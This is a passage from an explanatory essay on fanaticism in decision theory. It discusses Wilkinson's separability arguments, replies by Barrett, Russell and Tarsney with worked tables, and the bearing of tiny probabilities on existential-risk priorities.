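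The two independent St Petersburg games do not fit this pattern. Learning what the first paid replaces a gamble with a fixed amount, which could be 2, 4, 8 and so on, while the second game stays the same. The principle therefore does not apply, and the contradiction does not arise. Wilkinson defends the principle on the grounds that differences in value matter more fundamentally than absolute levels. If shifting all the payoffs leaves every difference the same, nothing relevant to the ranking has changed.

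This is the best of the four justifications, but it adds less support than it may seem to. Whenever the principle applies, one can treat the amount of the shift as a background that is independent of the underlying options. Given Background Independence, the new principle and independent separability therefore cover the same cases and give the same verdicts. Wilkinson has given a reason to accept independent separability, but not a weaker premise that implies it. A tail discounter can agree that only differences matter and still deny that a verdict that holds for each known background must hold when the background is uncertain. But a tail discounter who denies this faces the Indology problem in exactly the cases where the fanatic does not.

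### Correlated backgrounds

Barrett objects that independent separability does not capture the motivation for separability, which was that events we cannot affect should not matter to our choices. This applies equally to events correlated with the effects of our choices. Such correlations may be common, because we are uncertain about fundamental physics and human nature. Suppose someone is considering a project that will succeed only if people are naturally cooperative. If they are, life in ancient Egypt probably also went better. The project cannot affect Egypt, but its success is correlated with how well the Egyptians lived, so independent separability does not apply. Barrett adds that we cannot entirely rule out karma or a god who rewards good behavior, either of which would create further correlations.

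Wilkinson can reply that the argument needs only one suitable background, which may be hypothetical. If Risky is better than Safe when combined with an independent background, the principle implies that Risky is better on its own. Correlations between the real Egypt and the project do not affect that step. Wilkinson can also point out that Egypt may be irrelevant even where the principle does not apply. As long as all the expected values are finite, a fanatic who accepts expected value theory can ignore Egypt in the cooperation case too, because even a correlated background adds the same expected value to both options.

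If the correlation disappears once a hypothesis about human nature is fixed, one could also apply independent separability under each hypothesis and then combine the results. With finitely many hypotheses, combining them requires only a finite version of the Sure Thing Principle, which Russell shows to be compatible with fanaticism. But tail discounting and Buchak's theory violate even that version, so their defenders would not accept this step.

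These replies preserve the argument's logic, but Barrett's objection still weakens the support for its main premise. The intuition about Egypt supports ignoring both correlated and uncorrelated events, but Wilkinson must reject it for some correlated ones, as in the case of H and T. Independent separability must therefore rest mostly on the same-but-shifted principle. Barrett instead prefers a principle about the difference an act makes to what would happen anyway.

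### A cautious utility function that nearly obeys the principle

Another objection comes from a utility function that Russell uses, u(n) = −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives. It subtracts 1 from the bounded function 1 − 2⁻ⁿ used in the earlier sections. This changes no rankings, so one certain life is still better than a 0.2 chance of any number of lives.

Russell shows that this function satisfies Background Independence, and the same calculation extends to uncertain independent backgrounds. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. Since 2⁻⁽ˣ⁺ᶻ⁾ = 2⁻ˣ × 2⁻ᶻ, adding Z multiplies both options' scores by the expected value of 2⁻ᶻ. If that number is finite, the ranking cannot change.

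The function reversed its ranking in the five-state table only because that background was correlated with the prize. With an independent background that is equally likely to be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, Moderate scores about −0.19 and Fanatical about −0.31, so Moderate is still better. The function's rankings are similarly stable for any independent background that has a worst possible value or is normally distributed. So, on a realistic view of ancient Egypt, an anti-fanatic can satisfy independent separability.

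Wilkinson's argument affects this function only through backgrounds with a wide enough tail of bad outcomes. For a Laplace background, the expected value of 2⁻ᶻ is infinite once the scale reaches about 1.44. At scale 5, Safe ⊕ Background and Risky ⊕ Background both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility cannot rank them, although dominance still favors Risky. A flatter function, such as −2^(−n/1,000,000), gives finite expected utilities for much wider backgrounds, but for every function of this form, some Laplace background is too wide.

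The function also has a serious drawback when outcomes can be worse than nothing. Each further unit of loss must lower utility by twice as much as the one before, because Background Independence requires the same caution at every level. Falling from 1 to 0 lowers utility by 0.5, falling from 0 to −1 lowers it by 1, and falling from −1 to −2 lowers it by 2. Utility therefore has no lower limit, which leads to what Russell calls Negative Fanaticism: for any sure loss and any probability above zero, some finite loss is so large that risking it with that probability is worse than the sure loss.

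A sure loss of 1,000 scores −2¹⁰⁰⁰. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,030 scores lower, because 2³⁰ is more than a billion. Under the function, it is therefore better to accept the sure loss of 1,000 than the one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,030. Under expected value theory, the sure loss would be better only if the possible loss were above a trillion. Under the flatter function, it is better once the possible loss is above about 19.4 million.

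Wilkinson can reasonably answer that this is a poor way to avoid fanaticism, since someone who thinks tiny probabilities should not control our choices will object just as much when they are probabilities of disaster. The problem is also not specific to this function. Russell proves that the finite Sure Thing Principle, dominance and Background Independence, with some further assumptions about how outcomes compare, imply fanaticism about gains, about losses, or about both. One of those assumptions is that outcomes can be made worse without limit. If no outcome could be worse than an empty world, −2⁻ⁿ would satisfy dominance and independent separability without fanaticism of either kind. Wilkinson's argument therefore depends on outcomes being able to get worse without limit, even though its conclusion concerns only good outcomes.

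## How anti-fanatical rules answer, and what follows for existential risk

Barrett compares the rival rules using the first section's choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain (Charity) and a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of 10²⁷ happy lives (Research). Barrett then adds a 1 percent background chance that those lives will exist whatever the donor does.

| | 0.99 − 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
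| Research | 0 | 10²⁷ | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 10²⁷ |
| Charity ⊕ Background | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10²⁷ + 1,000 |
| Research ⊕ Background | 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

With Monton's threshold and no background, tail discounting ignores the 10⁻¹⁸ chance and ranks Charity above Research. With the background, the chance of a total of at least 10²⁷ is just over 1 percent, so the rule no longer ignores that outcome. Research then adds a billion lives in expectation and Charity adds a thousand, so the rule ranks Research above Charity. The ranking would also reverse if the 1 percent chance were independent of Research, because Research would still add about 980 million lives on this rule. Tail discounting therefore violates independent separability too.

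The two bounded utility functions from the first section, 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and 1 − 2^(−n/1,000,000), favor Charity both times, but they do badly in another case from Barrett. Someone is almost certain that the world contains ten billion people but gives a 10⁻¹⁸ probability to being the only person in it. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the other people exist, and the other adds a single life if the person is alone. Both functions favor the single life. At ten billion lives they are already so close to their upper bound that the near certainty of 10⁶⁰ more adds less expected utility than a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of adding one life to a world of one.

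Difference-making discounting applies only to what the donor adds. Subtracting the background from the last two rows of the table leaves Charity and Research as they were, so the rule ignores the 10⁻¹⁸ chance in both cases and favors Charity. Barrett leans towards this rule, though the paper's stated aim is only to show that the arguments for fanaticism fail.

### A vague threshold

Anyone who defends a rule that ignores small probabilities has to explain where the chain argument goes wrong. Barrett's version starts with one life for certain. Each step multiplies the prize by 10 and the probability by 0.99, so after 6,000 steps the prize is 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ lives with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁷. An anti-fanatic must refuse some step, perhaps when the probability is near 10⁻¹⁶, and it seems arbitrary to refuse there and not one step earlier or later.

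Barrett replies that the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but it does not follow that a single grain is a heap. In the same way, each trade in the chain can look good even though the whole series leads to a bad result. Barrett also compares the boundary to the one between innocent inattention and negligence, since no exact number of seconds marks how long a parent may look away from a child.

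This explains two judgments that otherwise seem to conflict. A 0.98 chance of saving 100 lives seems clearly better than a 0.99 chance of saving ten, while a 10⁻²⁷ chance of any prize does not seem better than saving one life for certain. A fanatic has to reject the second judgment. But vagueness gives little guidance about borderline probabilities, and it does not help with the separability arguments, which do not rely on a chain.

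### Judging an act by the difference it makes

For those arguments, Barrett returns to the reason for ignoring ancient Egypt, which is that nothing we do can affect it. Barrett thinks this reason supports baseline separability, where the baseline is whatever will happen regardless of the choice. If adding X to one baseline is at least as good as adding Y, the same must be true for every other baseline. Unlike finite and independent separability, this principle covers backgrounds that have infinitely many possible values or are correlated with the options. It is weaker than full separability because it does not apply when the added Z is something other than the baseline.

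Difference-making discounting satisfies the principle by design, but it must give up stochastic dominance. H and T are the St Petersburg games that pay on opposite sides of a coin. If H is the baseline, choosing H or T adds the same chances of the same payoffs, so baseline separability and dominance for differences rank H⊕H and T⊕H as equally good. Ordinary stochastic dominance ranks T⊕H higher. Barrett keeps dominance for differences and rejects it for totals.

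The same choice blocks the five-state proof. With the background as the baseline and a threshold above 0.2, a difference-making discounter picks Moderate, although Fanatical dominates it in the ordinary sense. The rule also avoids Wilkinson's newer argument, since it can favor Safe even when Risky ⊕ Background dominates.

Barrett points out that a fanatic could adopt baseline separability and dominance for differences as well. But difference-making discounting satisfies both principles, so they give no reason to prefer fanaticism. This seems right, and it moves the dispute to whether anyone who cares about how well the world goes can give up dominance for totals.

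Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that a purely benevolent person cannot. Here is one of their examples, with a fair coin and one number filled in:

| Value of the world | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 21 |

Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or 21, so B is better by dominance. But A makes a difference of 10 either way, while B makes a difference of either 0 or 21. If someone's utility is the square root of the difference they make, A has an expected utility of 3.16 and B has 2.29. That person picks A, even though it is worse for the world, to avoid the risk of achieving nothing.

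Greaves and colleagues also describe two donors who each choose between Safe, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and Risky, which saves four lives or none. If both choose Risky, exactly one of them will succeed. Donors who are cautious about their own impact both choose Safe. Together they save four lives and do the harm twice, when choosing Risky would have saved four lives without the harm.

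These examples concern risk aversion, but Greaves and colleagues note that ignoring tiny chances of making a difference leads to very similar problems. Suppose ten million people each hold a ticket in a lottery with exactly one winning ticket, which saves a trillion lives if used. Each person can either use their ticket or save one life for certain. Difference-making discounters with a threshold of one in a million would all ignore their tickets. Together they would save ten million lives, when using all the tickets would have saved a trillion for certain.

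Greaves and colleagues conclude that a preference about one's own impact is not pure benevolence, though they do not conclude that it is always wrong. Even this limited conclusion is a problem for Barrett's package in this debate, because Wilkinson asks which option is better for the world. Barrett accepts that some readers will find the loss of dominance too serious a drawback, and suggests that they return to tail discounting.

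### A losing cycle of trades

Difference-making discounting can also lead someone to pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. Barrett's example uses three lotteries and a threshold just above 5 percent, which is very high but keeps the numbers simple.

| Chance | Cold | Medium | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | $1,000,000 | $1,000,050 | $1,000,100 |
| 5 percent | $1,000,000 | $1,000,050 | $100 |
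| 5 percent | $1,000,000 | $50 | $100 |

Someone who starts with Cold sees Medium as a gain of $50 with a 5 percent chance of a huge loss. The rule ignores a 5 percent chance, so they pay a small fee to trade. Medium is now the baseline, and Hot again offers $50 more with a 5 percent chance of a huge loss, so they pay to trade again. Compared with Hot, Cold offers $100 less in most cases but has a 10 percent chance of being worth almost a million dollars more. The rule counts a 10 percent chance, so they pay a third fee to get Cold back.

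The cycle still arises with a lower threshold, but the main prize has to be larger. Tail discounting avoids this cycle because it is applied to totals, so it ranks Medium first, Cold second and Hot last whichever lottery the person already holds.

Barrett replies that fanatics are open to worse exploitation. Of the two independent St Petersburg games described earlier, one pays slightly more than the other. A fanatic who holds the worse game will pay a little to swap it for the better one and, after seeing what that one paid, will pay any finite sum to swap back. The possible loss has no limit. But this exploitation requires a game with no largest prize, which nobody could run, while Barrett's own cycle needs only three ordinary lotteries. A person could avoid both by sticking to a plan made in advance, so the comparison gives little support to either side.

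### Separate ceilings for near and far

Russell describes a model that denies fanaticism while keeping both stochastic dominance and full separability. It divides the world into a near part, which the choice affects, and a far part, which it does not. Each part has its own bounded utility function, and total utility is the sum of the two. The far part therefore adds the same expected utility to every option.

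If both parts use the function 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, the five-state example comes out like this:

| Expected utility | Fanatical | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Near part | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Far background | 0.6125 | 0.6125 |
| Total | 0.8125 | 1.1125 |

Moderate wins by the same margin whatever the background contains. When a single function covered the whole world, the background reversed the ranking.

The drawback is that the lives in any one region can contribute only a limited amount of value. Suppose two people live nearby and one lives far away. Losing the two nearby lives lowers utility by 0.75, and no number of new lives in the far region can raise it by more than 0.5. Utility also depends on how people are spread out. Ten lives in one region have a utility of about 0.999, but five in each of two regions have a utility of 1.9375. It is hard to see why moving five people to another galaxy should almost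 double the value of the outcome. Russell calls all the consistent options strange and does not endorse this one.

### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that anti-fanatics consider too narrow a set of cases. They usually compare a sure good with a tiny chance of a vast one. But someone who finds it fanatical to give up a sure good for that chance will probably also find it fanatical to give it up for a tiny increase in a 50 percent chance of the vast good. Voting has this structure, since a preferred candidate usually has some middling chance of winning and one more vote raises it very slightly.

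Tarsney therefore states a more general form of anti-fanaticism, which requires that some sure improvement always be better than shifting some small probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the outcomes are and whatever their starting probabilities. Tarsney then proves that this requirement leads to a cycle. The example below treats a probability of 1/3 as small, and the sure improvement is one extra life in every state.

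| | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P₁ | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table adds one life in every state and then removes four lives from one state. General anti-fanaticism favors every step, but the last row is certain to be worse than the first. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the table would need 10¹⁵ states, and the cycle would be just as long. Tarsney concedes that cycles this long are somewhat easier to tolerate but still thinks they are too serious a problem to accept.

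Tail discounting and bounded utility produce no such cycles, so they cannot be anti-fanatical in this general sense. Both must sometimes rank a small shift in probability above a sure improvement.

Tarsney suggests that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. A person may have no preference between neighboring rows of the table, while still preferring P₀ to P₃. Each choice then commits them to a ranking. Someone who has moved from P₀ to P₁ to P₂ now ranks P₂ at least as high as P₀, and therefore above P₃, so they have to stop at P₂. They can act like an anti-fanatic for a long time without incurring a sure loss.

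Wilkinson's argument still applies to this position, and Tarsney does not claim otherwise. Independent separability and dominance together imply that Risky is better than Safe, so anyone who has no preference between them must reject one of the two principles.

### What follows for existential risk

*Egyptology and Fanaticism* does not discuss existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Other philosophers make the connection, because some arguments for reducing these risks multiply a tiny probability by a huge number of future lives. Tarsney quotes a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that an interstellar civilization could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form. Bostrom inferred that even if this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth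 of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his figures imply 10³⁰.

Fanaticism alone does not support this inference. It implies only that some number of future lives would be large enough, and that number may be greater than 10⁵². We can treat Bostrom's case as a simple gamble with a 10⁻²² chance of 10⁵² lives. If utility is the square root of the number of lives, the gamble is worth as much as 100 million lives for certain, far fewer than its expected number of lives, 10³⁰. If utility is log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of lives, the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰, while saving one person has a utility of 1. Both functions are unbounded, so both imply fanaticism, but under the second it is better to save one person. Wilkinson's premises do support Bostrom's verdict on the gamble,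 because they imply near risk neutrality as well as fanaticism.

Most real work on existential risk, however, is not a gamble of this kind. As Tarsney points out, humanity has a substantial chance of surviving without any particular donor's help, and a well-chosen project raises that chance slightly. Suppose the chance is 50 percent, survival would lead to 10²⁷ lives, and a project raises the chance by 10⁻¹⁸. This case resembles Research, but with a larger background chance of success. Tail discounting counts those lives in full and values the project at a billion lives, just as expected value theory does.

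A bounded utility function need not rule out such projects either. Take the function 1 − 2^(−n/1,000,000), and suppose that extinction has a utility of 0, survival brings utility almost to its ceiling, and the risk of extinction is 10 percent. Saving one more person then adds almost no utility unless humanity dies out, because utility is otherwise already near the ceiling. Cutting the risk by more than about one in 14 million is therefore better than saving that person for certain. With the function 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, the cut would have to exceed 5 percentage points.

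Difference-making discounting is the rule most likely to dismiss work on existential risk, because its verdict depends on the chance that a project makes the difference between survival and extinction. However, Tarsney mentions that history may be so sensitive to small changes that every choice has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. If so, the chance of making an enormous difference is not tiny, and the rule gives the same answer as expected value theory.

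The verdict also depends on who is choosing. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, but reply in part that the probabilities are not very small for society as a whole. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, where the risk of death is much lower, at about one in a million.

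If the effect is proportional, a donor who gives $10,000 of that billion lowers the risk by only one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill agree that things are less clear for a single donor. They are inclined to trust intuitions about what society should do over intuitions about very low probabilities, and they tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not defeat their argument.

For a difference-making discounter, the answer depends on the threshold. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 excludes the billion-dollar program. Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 includes the program but excludes each of the 100,000 donors who could pay for it, which is the lottery-ticket problem again. Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion includes both the program and the individual donors. It would still exclude the donor in an example from Greaves and colleagues, where a $1,000 donation has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing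 extinction. Kosonen (2023) argues more generally in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities does not undermine the case for giving priority to the far future.

Fanaticism doesn't reliably support the case for working on existential risk either. Barrett notes that, with a few widely accepted assumptions, fanaticism implies that any chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than any guaranteed finite good. Nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible, so a consistent fanatic would have to look for slight differences in the chances of bringing it about, and would work on existential risk only to the extent that survival improved those chances.
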